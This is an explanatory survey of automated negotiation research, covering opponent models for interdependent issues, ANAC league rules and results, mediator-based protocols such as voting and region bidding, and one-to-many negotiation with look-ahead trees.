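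BraveCat estimated the utility of a candidate bid from distances between bids, assuming that an opponent likes bids similar to its own offers. This method needs no assumption about which issues interact, but it is less reliable when there are many issues. In the couple's two-issue deal, a mixture differs from the nearest good bid on half the issues. If the same deal had 48 other issues, a mixture would differ on only one issue in 50 and look almost perfect.

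A bid's distance from the opponent's offer is a decent guide to its value to the opponent when each box restricts few issues, but a poor one when boxes restrict many. Suppose an offer lies in a box that allows four of ten values on each issue it restricts, and the agent changes one of 50 issues at random. The new bid falls outside the box only 2.7% of the time if the box restricts two issues, but 33% of the time if it restricts 25. Utility functions whose boxes restrict many issues are also the hardest for agents to search.

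### Learning a utility graph

If only a few issues interact, most of the counters kept for pairs are wasted. Robu, Somefun and La Poutré dealt with this in the 2005 paper that introduced utility graphs. Their seller bargains with a buyer over bundles of items and starts with a graph of every interaction a buyer might plausibly have. For each cluster in the graph, the seller keeps an estimated value for every combination of the cluster's items. When the buyer makes an offer, the seller raises its estimates for the combinations in that offer relative to the others, then proposes the bundle with the largest estimated joint gain. In their simulations, this method led to Pareto-efficient deals in few steps without a mediator.

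For the couple, month and place would form a cluster, and the venue would learn the value of June in the garden as a combination. If 50 issues with ten values each had 50 linked pairs, the agent would need 5,000 counters instead of 122,500, and each would collect data faster. An unnecessary link in the starting graph only slows learning, but a missing link is worse because the agent then treats the two issues as independent and repeats the frequency model's mistake.

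In 2006 Robu and La Poutré built the starting graph from the deals of earlier buyers, using collaborative filtering, the technique behind online shops' recommendations. If half of all past couples chose June and half chose the garden, about a quarter would have chosen both if the two choices were unrelated. If 40% chose both, the two are probably linked. Earlier buyers can want different things from the current one, as long as the same issues interact in their preferences.

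This suits a shop with thousands of customers, but it doesn't help against a stranger with unusual preferences. Agents in ANAC's 2026 competition couldn't use it because the rules forbid them to save any information between negotiations, even though they meet the same opponents repeatedly.

### Whether modelling pays

Opponent models for additive scenarios have little room left to improve. When Baarslag and colleagues compared models from competition entries, the best were close to perfectly accurate. An agent may not even need a model in these scenarios. De Jonge's MiCRO strategy, which has none, sorts all bids by its own utility and works down the list, making a new bid only when the opponent has made at least as many different bids as it has. De Jonge found that it outperformed the best agents from several ANAC editions, and argued that the additive scenarios were too simple to serve as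 a benchmark. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* extends the strategy to negotiations with more than two parties. MiCRO needs a sorted list of every bid, so it can't run unmodified on an outcome space of 10⁵⁰.

The evidence for interdependent issues is thin. The three 2014 finalists whose models could represent combinations or closeness between whole bids, kGAgent, AgentYK and BraveCat, came seventh, eighth and ninth of ten on individual utility. AgentM came first with simpler methods. These rankings are only weak evidence against elaborate models, because the agents also differed in how they searched and conceded, and Aydoğan and colleagues give no accuracy figures for any of the models.

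DoNA, which came second, is the best-known case against trying to learn the opponent's preferences. Its designers, Erez and Zuckerman, thought elaborate learning helps little in a single encounter. DoNA treated the utility of bids as normally distributed, estimated the mean μ and standard deviation σ from random samples, and set its minimum acceptable utility at 1.2μ + 2.4σ. With a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.15, that minimum is 0.72, which only about one random bid in 400 would reach. DoNA's last place in the organisers' follow-up is weak evidence against this view, since its preset strategy probably explains that result.

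The closest thing to a measurement is Mori and Ito's test on utility functions from the 2014 competition, in which using the opponent's offers and the values that appeared often in them raised its utility. Even this crude evidence helped against non-additive opponents, though the test didn't separate the effect of counting values from the effect of the search.

Modelling the opponent's behaviour is easier than modelling its preferences, and interactions between issues do much less harm to it. E2Agent, the descendant of the 2010 winner, set its target with

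target(t) = 1 − (1 − E(t))·t^α

where E(t) is the best offer it expects to receive, measured in its own utility. It estimated E(t) from the average and variance of the offers so far, each of which it could look up exactly. With E = 0.7 and α = 3, the target is 0.96 halfway through and 0.7 at the deadline. None of this requires a theory of what the opponent likes. The agent can tell that the offers are improving without knowing why, and it needs a preference model only to find a trade that the opponent hasn't thought of.

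### A league that rewards concealment

A good opponent model gives a negotiator an advantage, so the other side has a reason to make that model less accurate. ANL 2026 made this the main challenge. ANAC gives the example of Anna and Bart, who are sharing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best, then apples, then bananas. Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If both are honest, Anna might get the cherries, Bart the bananas, and each half of the apples. If Anna pretends that bananas are her favourite too, Bart will think she is making a concession when she gives them up, and she can ask for all the cherries and apples in return.

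Each agent's score is its normalised gain from the deal plus a share of one extra point. For agent A the share is

τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B))

where τ(A) measures how well A's estimate of B's utility function ranks the outcomes. The measure is Kendall's tau-b. It takes every pair of outcomes, subtracts the number of pairs that the estimate puts in the wrong order from the number it puts in the right order, and divides by the number of pairs, with a correction for ties. The result runs from −1 to 1, and ANAC rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

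Take the venue's estimates of the couple when the couple make seven offers of one kind and three of the other. The frequency model has three pairs right, two wrong and one tied, so τ is 0.59. The pair count has five right and one tied, for a τ of 0.96. If two agents had these levels of accuracy about each other, the extra point would split 0.62 to 0.38. (With five offers of each kind, the frequency model ties all the bids, and tau-b isn't defined.)

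An uninformed guess has a τ of about 0.5, so an agent that models its opponent perfectly gets two thirds of the point if the opponent only guesses. An agent can push its opponent's share below a third only by making the opponent's estimate worse than chance, or if the opponent submits no estimate, which counts as zero. The agents divide the point whether or not they reach a deal. If both conceal their preferences equally well, each still gets half, but they are less likely to find a good trade, so their deals are likely to be worse.

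The formula compares two rankings of outcomes, whatever functions produced them, so it doesn't assume additive preferences. The additive assumption comes from the tools. Two of the three example agents in ANAC's tutorial use a frequency model, and the third assumes that the opponent's utility is the inverse of its own. The inverse of the venue's utility orders three pairs of the couple's bids correctly and three incorrectly, which is no better than guessing, and it ranks January in the hall last. A party with interdependent issues would conceal its preferences from agents like these just by making honest offers.

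ANAC announced the winners in Bremen on August 20, 2026. The leaderboard in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) covers 25,600 negotiations over eight scenarios in a tournament held before the final, so it is not the final ranking. ChangAgent led with 5,154 points, followed by AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 and Snake with 5,020, while the default agent scored 1,245. Snake was not among the 32 entries cleared for the official competition because it broke the naming rules. The totals combine the gain from deals with the extra point, so a high score could come from estimating well, hiding well or bargaining hard.

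## Protocols with a mediator

Much of the research on interdependent issues changes the protocol instead of the agent, because an agent may be unable to work out what its opponent wants. The parties report to a mediator, usually another program, which proposes deals or searches for one that suits them all.

### Voting on one contract

Klein and colleagues adapted a technique that Howard Raiffa described in 1982 for human negotiators. In Raiffa's technique, the parties criticise a single draft instead of exchanging offers. Klein and colleagues' mediator starts from a random contract and repeatedly changes one clause in the last version that both parties accepted. The parties vote on each change, and the talks end after a fixed number of proposals.

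The parties can vote in two ways. A hill-climber accepts a change only if the change raises its own utility. An annealer also accepts some changes that lower its utility, but fewer as its temperature falls, as in simulated annealing.

Suppose the mediator opens the wedding talks with June in the garden, worth 1.0 to the couple and 0.1 to the venue. Changing the month or the place alone lowers the couple's utility by at least 0.7, so a hill-climbing couple rejects both changes and the talks end with June in the garden. An annealing couple at a temperature of 1 accepts January in the garden about half the time. If they do, the venue agrees, and changing the place next gives January in the hall, worth 0.8 to the couple and 0.9 to the venue. Social welfare rises from 1.1 to 1.7, but the couple are 0.2 worse off than if they had rejected the first change.

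Klein and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations. The table gives each party's utility as a share of the best it could get, and social welfare as a share of the highest possible.

| Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 1's utility | Party 2's utility | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climber | Hill-climber | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Annealer | Annealer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Hill-climber | Annealer | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

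At a high temperature, an annealer accepts almost any proposal, so a hill-climber on the other side can move the contract towards the one it prefers. Against an annealer, a party gets 0.99 by hill-climbing and 0.84 by annealing. Against a hill-climber, it gets 0.73 by hill-climbing and 0.51 by annealing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each party does better by hill-climbing in both cases, but if both do so they get about 0.73 each instead of the 0.84 they would get if both annealed.

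Klein and colleagues tried two remedies that change the agents' strategies. A tit-for-tat agent starts as an annealer and switches to hill-climbing if its opponent seems to be a hill-climber. It judges this by how often the opponent accepts proposals, but the difference becomes clear only after several hundred proposals, when the parties have settled much of the contract. Against a hill-climber, an annealer earned 180 points, a tit-for-tat agent 340 and another hill-climber 400, so hill-climbing was still the best reply. The other remedy, starting the annealer at a low temperature, protected it from exploitation, but social welfare was then only slightly better than with two hill-climbers.

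### Letting the mediator take the risk

Their solution was to move the annealing into the mediator. The parties can vote as hill-climbers, and the mediator sometimes continues from a contract that one or both of them rejected, less often as the talks go on. With plain yes/no votes this gave much lower social welfare than two annealing agents did. Klein and colleagues therefore had each party mark its votes as strong or weak, and the mediator converts them into points:

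- strong accept: 1
- weak accept: 0
- weak reject: −1
- strong reject: −2

The mediator adds the two parties' points and keeps any contract that scores zero or more. A strong accept therefore outweighs a weak reject, and the contract can change in ways that hurt one party a little and help the other a lot. Social welfare averaged about 99% of the optimum, although each vote contained only two bits of information.

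A party can cheat by calling all its votes strong. To prevent this, Klein and colleagues first limited the number of strong votes, but a low limit threw away useful information and a high limit let a cheating party save its strong votes for the end. They then had the mediator count "mixed wins", cases where it keeps a contract that one party supports and the other opposes, and never let either party get more than three mixed wins ahead. In *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, Klein, Faratin and colleagues present this "parity-maintaining" mediator as a refinement of the annealing approach. The table gives the two parties' utilities with and without the rule.

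| How the parties vote | Without the parity rule | With the parity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both truthfully | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.84 and 0.84 |
| One exaggerates, the other is truthful | 0.93 and 0.66 | 0.78 and 0.81 |
| Both exaggerate | 0.81 and 0.81 | 0.79 and 0.79 |

Under the rule, each party does better by being honest, whether or not the other exaggerates, and two truthful parties still reach 98% of the highest social welfare. Without it, the parties are back in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by exaggerating whatever the other does.

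The rule works because it makes mixed wins scarce, and an exaggerator wastes them on small gains. When an exaggerator rejects a contract that a truthful party accepts, the rejection is always strong, so the total is −1 if the truthful party accepts strongly and −2 if it accepts weakly. The mediator keeps such contracts only as random exceptions, which are more frequent at −1. The truthful party's wins therefore go mostly to contracts that it values highly.

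This evidence comes from simulations of agents that exaggerated constantly, at random or near the end, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of dishonesty. For example, a party could object weakly to a contract that it mildly likes. If the other party strongly accepts, the mediator keeps the contract and counts it as a win for the other party, so the party that lied is now owed a win. The utility functions were also fairly easy to search because only pairs of clauses interacted. Annealing is slow. In the experiments, contracts between annealing agents settled after about 800 proposals, compared with 100 for hill-climbers. Every vote also reveals something about a party's preferences.

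### Sending regions instead of single deals

The bidding-based protocol of Ito and colleagues replaces hundreds of votes with one message from each agent. It works with any number of agents whose utility functions are made of hypercube constraints:

1. Each agent samples a fixed number of random bids.
2. It adjusts each sample by simulated annealing to find a good bid nearby.
3. For each good bid, it finds all the boxes that contain the bid. It sends the mediator the region where those boxes overlap, together with the region's utility.
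4. The mediator searches for places where at least one region from every agent overlaps, and picks the one with the highest total utility.

With a mediator, an agent offers whole sets of deals at once, and it needs sets that are valuable to it and likely to overlap with those of the other agents. Unlike in alternating offers, it has no target utility to lower, and it needs no opponent model because the mediator does the matching.

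In an example with three constraints from Aydoğan and colleagues, the bid (2, 3) lies in a band worth 5 and a rectangle worth 10. An agent that has found this bid sends the region where the two overlap, with a utility of 15. To do this, the agent has to read its own constraints, which the rules of the 2014 competition forbade.

Ito and colleagues found that the protocol substantially outperformed earlier methods in large nonlinear outcome spaces. Ito, Klein and Hattori (2008) add that it is complete under certain conditions, which normally means that it finds a deal if there is one.

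The weak point is the mediator's search, because the mediator may have to check *b*ⁿ combinations if *n* agents each send *b* regions. Ito and colleagues capped the number of combinations at 6.4 million, which limits how many regions each agent can send.

| Agents | Regions each agent can send |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,529 |
| 3 | 185 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 6 | 13 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 14 | 3 |

Three or four regions may be enough if they are large, but small regions rarely overlap. Suppose two agents each send a randomly positioned region that restricts the same six issues. If the regions allow four of ten values on each issue, they overlap 19% of the time. If they allow two values, they overlap less than 0.1% of the time. With more agents, overlap is even less likely because all the regions must share at least one point.

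### Trading utility for size

Marsa-Maestre, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues showed that the protocol's performance collapses when the boxes are narrow. They describe a remedy in detail in a paper for *ACAN2009*, a workshop volume that Ito, Zhang and colleagues (2009) edited. Each agent rates a region by a quality factor:

Q = u^α · v^(1−α)

Here *u* is the region's utility, *v* is its volume (the number of deals it contains) and α, between 0 and 1, is the agent's attitude to risk. An agent with a low α prefers large regions, which are more likely to lead to a deal. Suppose one region is worth 100 and contains 4 deals, and another is worth 60 and contains 64. With α = 0.5, the small region scores 20 and the large one 62. With α = 0.9, the scores are 72 and 60, so the agent prefers the small one. The preference switches at an α of about 0.84.

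The right α probably depends on the number of issues, because a region's volume grows exponentially with that number and its utility does not. If one region allows two values on each of ten issues and another allows four, the second is 1,024 times larger. At α = 0.5, the smaller region would need 1,024 times the utility to score as well. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues used 0.5 in all their experiments and left the effect of α to later work.

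They added the quality factor, Q, to two ways of generating regions. The first is the original protocol's annealing, which now looks for high Q instead of high utility. The second works on the constraints directly and looks for the most valuable set of boxes that all overlap. It treats each box as a node in a graph, with an edge between any two boxes that don't overlap, and the nodes exchange messages about their value.

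In the example with three constraints, the box worth 12 does not overlap the band worth 5 or the rectangle worth 10. It receives the messages 5 and 10, and drops out because 12 is less than their sum, 15. It sends the band 12 − 10 = 2 and the rectangle 12 − 5 = 7. Each is worth more than the message it receives, so both stay, and the agent has found the region worth 15. The method always gives the same answer for the same constraints, so each agent runs it on many random subsets. With the quality factor, the agent draws ten subsets for each region and uses the one with the highest product of Q values.

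The mediator now draws up to 6.4 million random combinations from all the regions the agents send, favouring regions with a high Q, instead of checking every combination of a few regions.

Marsa-Maestre and colleagues ran 100 negotiations per setting and compared the outcomes with the deal that maximised the product of all the agents' utilities. A failed negotiation scored 0. With six agents and six issues, both original methods did well on wide boxes, but their median score fell to zero on narrow ones. The versions with the quality factor gave up some utility for size, so they did slightly worse on wide boxes, but they still reached acceptable scores on the narrowest. The next table gives the share of the optimum that the constraint-based method reached when boxes were at most four values wide.

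| Agents | Version | 6 issues | 10 issues | 14 issues | 20 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Original | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | With quality factor | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 10 | Original | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | With quality factor | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | With quality factor | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

If these figures are medians, as in the other experiment, a zero means at least half of the negotiations failed.

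The improvement is large, but the quality factor may not account for all of it. With 14 agents, each could send only three regions under the original rules. The new mediator had no such limit, and agents could generate up to 200 regions per issue. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues didn't test the new mediator with the old regions, so some of the gain may come from sending more regions. The new mediator also found a deal in about a fifth of the time, while the agents took about 10% longer to prepare their regions.

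### Settling groups of issues separately

A mediator can also make the problem smaller by dividing the issues into groups. In a protocol that Fujita developed with Ito and Klein, the mediator puts strongly interacting issues in the same group, and the parties then reach an agreement on each group. Fifty issues with ten values each make 10⁵⁰ possible deals, but ten groups of five issues have only 100,000 possible agreements each, or a million in total.

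Fujita reports good outcomes and better scalability than earlier protocols, but the parties ignore any interaction between groups. If the month and the place of the wedding fell into different groups, the couple could again end up with June in the hall. The graph method in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* avoids this problem, but it needs a sparse graph. Grouping can run on a dense one, with errors that depend on how much interaction there is between groups.

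### Regions without a mediator

Two agents can also exchange regions directly. Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues (2011), in *A Region-Based Multi-Issue Negotiation Protocol for Non-Monotonic Utility Spaces*, let them start with large regions and zoom in:

1. Both agents propose a box-shaped region of the same size at the same time.
2. Each agent samples deals inside the other's region and calculates the share that meets its current target utility.
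3. If the share is high enough, the agent accepts. If it is too low but the surrounding area looks good, the agent asks the other to move the region in a certain direction. Otherwise it rejects.
4. Once they agree on a region, they repeat the process with smaller regions inside it, until a region is small enough to count as a single deal.
5. If they get stuck, they go back to a larger size and try elsewhere.

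This could solve the problem of the two colleagues who were proposing 10:00 and 11:00 to each other forever. One is free from 8:00 to 10:00 and from 16:00 to 18:00, and the other from 11:00 to 12:00 and from 17:00 to 18:00. Suppose they first agree on the region from 8:00 to 13:00, in which each has some free time. When they try to narrow it, they find no shorter period that suits both, so they go back and try 13:00 to 18:00. They can narrow that region to 17:00 to 18:00.

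Lopez-Carmona and colleagues compared their protocol with one in which agents offer the single deal closest to the opponent's last offer. The utility functions were sums of 50 bell-shaped hills, either wide ("smooth") or narrow ("complex"). The table gives the share of negotiations that failed when agents offered single deals.

| Issues | Smooth functions | Complex functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
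| 5 | 2% | 28% |
| 10 | 60% | 96% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

With region offers and ten issues, no negotiation failed on the smooth functions. On the complex ones, the failure rate depended on the threshold for the largest regions, which is the share of a region's deals that must be good enough for an agent to accept it. At a threshold of 10%, 50% to 70% of the negotiations failed, depending on how the agents conceded, while almost none failed at 0.5%. Agents with fixed targets failed in only 25 of 19,440 negotiations when they used several region sizes and a threshold of 0.5% or 2%. A low threshold suits complex functions because good deals are a tiny part of any large region, so an agent with a high threshold rejects regions that contain some.

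The comparison favours region offers in that the agents using them had no fixed deadline, while those offering single deals had 10 to 20 rounds. Region offers typically took 60 to 70 rounds on the complex functions. Despite the low failure rate, the deals were also less efficient on these functions. In the best configurations with ten region sizes, they were 0.22 to 0.34 from the Pareto frontier, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 when utilities rose or fell steadily on every issue.

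### Disclosure, trust and exaggeration

The protocols differ greatly in how much the parties reveal. Klein and colleagues' mediator gets two bits per vote. In the bidding-based protocol, an agent in a two-party negotiation can send about 2,500 regions with their utilities, nearly a full description of the deals it likes. Without a mediator, the opponent sees the regions, and each request to move a region reveals which direction the agent prefers.

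Fujita's thesis describes several protocols with a mediator. In one, agents that have revealed more of their utility functions get more influence over the others, which reduces the total private information needed for an agreement. In another, the agents that have revealed the most act as representatives. They agree on a deal among themselves and propose it to the rest, so the mediator has fewer combinations to check.

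Other protocols in the thesis use cryptography to hide the utilities even from the mediators. In a simple version, the couple value a deal at 80 and split this into 413 and −333, while the venue values it at 90 and splits this into −250 and 340. One mediator receives 413 and −250, which add up to 163. The other receives −333 and 340, which add up to 7. The mediators add these sums to get the deal's total utility, 170, but neither learns what the deal is worth to either party. The protection fails if the mediators pool the numbers they received. With only two parties, publishing the total would also let the couple work out the venue's utility by subtracting their own 80.

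A mediator that keeps the parties' information secret can still favour one of them. In an open system, the parties may have no way to check who runs the mediator. A mediator that uses simulated annealing is especially hard to check, because it is supposed to ignore some rejections at random, so favouritism could look like chance. Negotiating without a mediator avoids this problem, but each party then depends on its own search and on what the other side chooses to reveal.

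The parties also have reasons to misreport. Klein and colleagues measured this incentive for votes and designed a rule against it, but the experiments with regions assume that agents report their true utilities. If the couple and the venue both list all four deals honestly, the mediator chooses January in the hall, which has the highest total, 1.7, and is worth 0.8 to the couple. If the couple list only June in the garden, it is the only deal on both lists, so they get 1.0 and the venue gets 0.1. The venue can also list only one deal, January in the hall. If both parties do this, their lists have no deal in common and the negotiation fails.

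## Utility that depends on several deals together

The couple and the venue settle the month and the place in one deal, so neither side is bound to a month before it knows the place. But if the speaker who values a projector and a screen together at 1 and either alone at 0.1 has to rent them from different firms, the speaker must sign with one firm before knowing whether the other will agree. The first contract will turn out to be worth 1 or 0.1, depending on talks that haven't started, and an agent needs a value for it now to decide what to offer and accept.

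In one-to-many negotiation, a center agent negotiates separately with each of several edge agents, either one after another or all at once. Each edge agent's utility depends only on its own deal, while the center agent's utility depends on the whole set of deals.

### The center agent's utility function

In 2025 Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, in *A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation*, classified 22 papers by how the deals depend on each other. Their main distinction is between local and global utility functions. A local function first scores each deal separately and then combines the scores:

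u(x₁, …, xₘ) = f(u₁(x₁), …, uₘ(xₘ))

Here xᵢ is the deal with opponent *i*, or no deal, and uᵢ is its score. A global function gives a value only to the complete set of deals.

A job hunter who talks to several employers and takes the best offer has a local function, because the total is the maximum of the offers' scores. The total isn't additive, though each score can be a weighted sum over salary and office days. With an offer worth 0.6 in hand, a second one worth 0.8 adds 0.2 and one worth 0.5 adds nothing. Each deal either raises the score that later offers must beat or leaves it unchanged, so the job hunter never loses by accepting a poor offer at the last moment.

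A buyer with a target quantity has a global utility function, because whether more units are good or bad depends on how many the buyer already has. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2025* (2025) describes a buyer who wants exactly 10 units and can get up to five from each of four sellers. The utility is 1 at 10 units and falls gradually above and below that. Of the 1,296 possible combinations of purchases, 146 add up to 10.

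A budget works as a validity constraint, so any set of deals that exceeds it has a utility of zero. Florijn and colleagues point out that further purchases can't repair an overspent budget, so an agent can ignore every plan that continues from one. When the goal is to collect a complete set of items, further purchases can't undo a complete set, and an agent that may cancel deals can first secure any full set and then look for cheaper replacements. A target quantity has neither property, since a buyer who needs exactly 10 units can still reach the target after buying eight and can still exceed it after buying 10.

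Half of the surveyed papers study agents that need only one deal. Florijn and colleagues found no earlier work on agents that make several deals in sequence, the task ANAC set for its main league that year.

### Two phone calls

ANAC's example is Claire, who wants to have dinner with friends on one or two of three evenings. She phones Ace first and then Bo, and she never cancels a dinner once she has agreed to it. Only the days matter to her. The slides by Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag (2025), in *Automated Negotiation League 2025*, give all six of her utilities:

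| Dinners | Claire's utility |
|---|---|
| Monday | 0.5 |
| Tuesday | 0.7 |
| Wednesday | 0.4 |
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.3 |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | 0.3 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 0.9 |

Tuesday is the best single day, but it rules out the best pair. If Ace agrees to Tuesday, Claire should turn down both of Bo's remaining days and keep her 0.7. If Ace agrees to Monday, she gets 0.9 if Bo accepts Wednesday and 0.5 if he doesn't. With *p* as the probability that Bo accepts, Monday is the better first deal when

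0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) > 0.7

which means *p* has to be above one half. Starting with Wednesday is riskier because Wednesday alone is worth only 0.4, so Bo would have to accept Monday with a probability above 0.6.

Claire's fallback in the first call isn't fixed either. If she is certain that Bo will take Tuesday, she still gets 0.7 without a deal with Ace. Her reservation value for each call is what she can expect from the remaining calls, and it is usually lower near the end of the sequence. According to ANAC, a seller is in a stronger position if it is the last one the buyer negotiates with. Suppose a buyer wants 10 units, loses 0.1 for each unit above or below that target, and has seven units with one seller left. That seller can insist on selling four units, because the buyer would get 0.9 with the deal and 0.7 without it.

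The order of the calls matters too. Suppose Ace will accept any day and Bo accepts Wednesday with a probability of 0.4. If Claire calls Ace first, her best choice is Tuesday, with a utility of 0.7. If she calls Bo first, she can try for Wednesday and fall back on Tuesday with Ace, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78. In ANAC's league the order was fixed, so the agents couldn't choose whom to call first.

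### Looking ahead over a tree

The center agent can do Claire's calculation for any number of negotiations by building a tree. Each level is one negotiation, and each branch is one possible result, including no deal. The agent knows its own utility function, so it can look up the value at the end of every path. It then works backwards, setting the value of each branch to the average value of the branches that follow it, weighted by how likely each one is.

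The probabilities are the weak point, because the agent knows nothing yet about opponents it hasn't met. RUFL, the agent by Seo, Nguyen and Wang, in *Looking Ahead to Win*, derives them from the values themselves with a softmax:

pₖ = e^(uₖ/T) / Σ e^(uⱼ/T)

Here uₖ is the expected utility of result *k*, and T is a temperature. When T is low, nearly all the probability goes to the results that are best for the center agent, and when T is high, all results are about equally likely.

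In *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) call such agents "contingent". Pessimistic agents assume that all later talks will fail, and optimistic agents assume that they will go exactly to plan. The table applies the three approaches to Claire's call with Ace, using a softmax temperature of 0.2.

| Result with Ace | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Softmax tree |
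|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Tuesday | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Wednesday | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| No deal | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

The pessimist asks for Tuesday and gives up any chance of a utility of 0.9. The optimist rates Monday and Wednesday equally, although Monday is the safer first request.

The softmax is wrong in two ways here. It gives Tuesday a value of 0.61 because it puts some weight on a second dinner that would spoil the week, even though Claire would refuse it. It also puts Wednesday slightly ahead of Monday, because Bo's refusal would hurt Claire more after Wednesday and the formula treats results that are bad for her as unlikely. At a very high temperature the order reverses, to 0.57 for Monday and 0.53 for Wednesday, but these figures also contain no information about Bo.

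Better probabilities would have to come from the opponents' behaviour. Florijn, Tijdeman and colleagues (2025) tested ways to predict the outcome of a negotiation while it is still running. Gaussian processes, which fit a curve to the data and estimate its uncertainty, did best in most settings. Such predictions help an agent that is in several negotiations at once, but not one that is waiting to meet its next opponent.

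### Cutting the tree down

Claire's tree is tiny. Three opponents with 100 possible deals each give a million combinations, and five opponents with 1,000 deals each give 10¹⁵. By default, ANL's software generates scenarios with five opponents and three issues of seven values each. Each opponent then has 343 possible deals, or 344 results counting failure, which gives about 4.8 trillion combinations.

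Many of these scenarios are easier than their size suggests because the generator's default utility function is a linear combination of the separate scores. An agent such as CARC2025, by Ma and colleagues, can therefore handle each negotiation on its own. When the deals depend on each other, the entrants saved work in several ways.

RUFL stops at a fixed depth and scores the unfinished path as if all the remaining negotiations failed. Looking two negotiations ahead in a default scenario takes 344² = 118,336 look-ups instead of 4.8 trillion. The agent plans again before each new negotiation, with one fewer remaining. But stopping early can make the agent miss the value of deals that are only useful together. If a buyer needs 10 units and loses 0.2 utility for each missing unit, any total of five or less is worth nothing, so an agent that looks only at the current seller would rate every possible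 deal at zero.

Sampling replaces the full set of futures with a random selection, as in The Memorizer and kAgent. A few hundred samples give a good estimate of an average, however large the tree is, but they may easily miss a rare combination that is much better than the rest.

Dynamic programming merges sequences of deals that lead to the same situation. For a buyer with a target quantity, buying five units and then two leaves the same problem as buying three and then four. Ten sellers with zero to five units each make about 60 million sequences, but the running total can take only 46 values before the last seller, and checking every option at every total for all ten sellers takes 1,410 steps. *Astrat3m* (Wang and Chen, 2025) uses dynamic programming for the center agent and switches to a search with limited resources when there are too many combinations. Merging depends on being able to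 summarise past deals briefly, as the running total does here. If the utility function is an arbitrary table over complete sets of deals, no two sequences are equivalent, so none can be merged.

The agent in *EOHNegotiator* (Eiluz, Weinberg and Cohen, 2025) keeps only one plan. After each negotiation, it treats the finished deals as fixed, uses brute force to find the best combination it can still reach, and makes that its new target. Eiluz, Weinberg and Cohen name the brute-force search as the agent's greatest weakness because the agent may run out of time.

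CARC2025 combines an optimistic step with a pessimistic one. It first keeps the combinations whose utility is close to the best still possible, then ranks them by what they would be worth if all later talks failed. In Claire's case, only Monday with Wednesday passes the first step unless the tolerance is wide, and the second step puts Monday first. The agent therefore avoids the optimist's tie, but it would ask Ace for Monday even if Bo were almost certain to refuse Wednesday.

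### Waiting for the last offer

The 2025 scenarios had no discount, so RUFL rejects every offer until the last step and, until then, asks only for deals with high estimated utility. Meanwhile, it uses the tree to record what each of the opponent's offers would be worth to itself. Seo and colleagues assume that the opponent concedes on a time-based curve and that its interests are opposed to the center agent's, so these values should rise as the deadline nears. RUFL fits a curve to these values with two unknowns, the most the opponent will ever concede and how late it concedes, and uses the curve to estimate the value at the deadline.

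Suppose the opponent's offers are worth 0.15 to the center agent halfway through and 0.38 after 80% of the time. The curve 0.6·t² fits both, so RUFL would use its final turn to propose a deal worth about 0.6 to itself. This is close to the best available strategy against an opponent that concedes steadily. It works less well if the two sides' interests aren't opposed. For example, if a friend of Claire's first offers Monday because it suits him best and later offers Tuesday, a curve fitted to his offers can't be used to predict how much he will concede.

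### The 2025 results

Seventeen teams entered the league and 12 reached the final. Each agent's score was the average of its mean utility as center and its mean utility as edge. Each finalist played center more than 43,000 times over two runs of the tournament. The table takes the winners' scores from Aydoğan and colleagues, the other finalists' scores from the organisers' slides, and the qualifying order from ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025).

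| Final rank | Agent | As center | As edge | Score | Qualifying rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RUFL | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 | 3 |
| 1 | SAC Agent | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 | 1 |
| 3 | UFunAtAgent | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 | 11 |
| 4 | A4E | 0.650 | 0.087 | 0.369 | 7 |
| 5 | Wagent | 0.610 | 0.090 | 0.350 | 12 |
| 6 | JeemNegotiator | 0.599 | 0.085 | 0.342 | 5 |
| 7 | Astrat3m | 0.594 | 0.088 | 0.341 | 6 |
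| 8 | ProbaBot | 0.496 | 0.087 | 0.292 | 2 |
| 9 | SmartNegotiator | 0.490 | 0.077 | 0.283 | 9 |
| 10 | KDY | 0.434 | 0.091 | 0.262 | 4 |
| 11 | OzUAgent | 0.417 | 0.088 | 0.253 | 8 |
| 12 | CARC2025 | 0.363 | 0.094 | 0.229 | 10 |

SAC Agent, from the University of Tehran, shared first place with RUFL, from Rutgers. SAC Agent is named after Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning method. It follows a time-based concession strategy, and the trained model sets how fast it concedes.

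The center role decided the ranking. Center scores varied by 0.37 and edge scores by only 0.03, and the agent with the best edge score came last. Aydoğan and colleagues don't explain why the edge scores were so low. Wang and Chen's agent had scored more than 0.85 in the edge role against the standard practice opponents but got 0.088 in the final, so practice results from this league are poor evidence of how an agent will do in the final.

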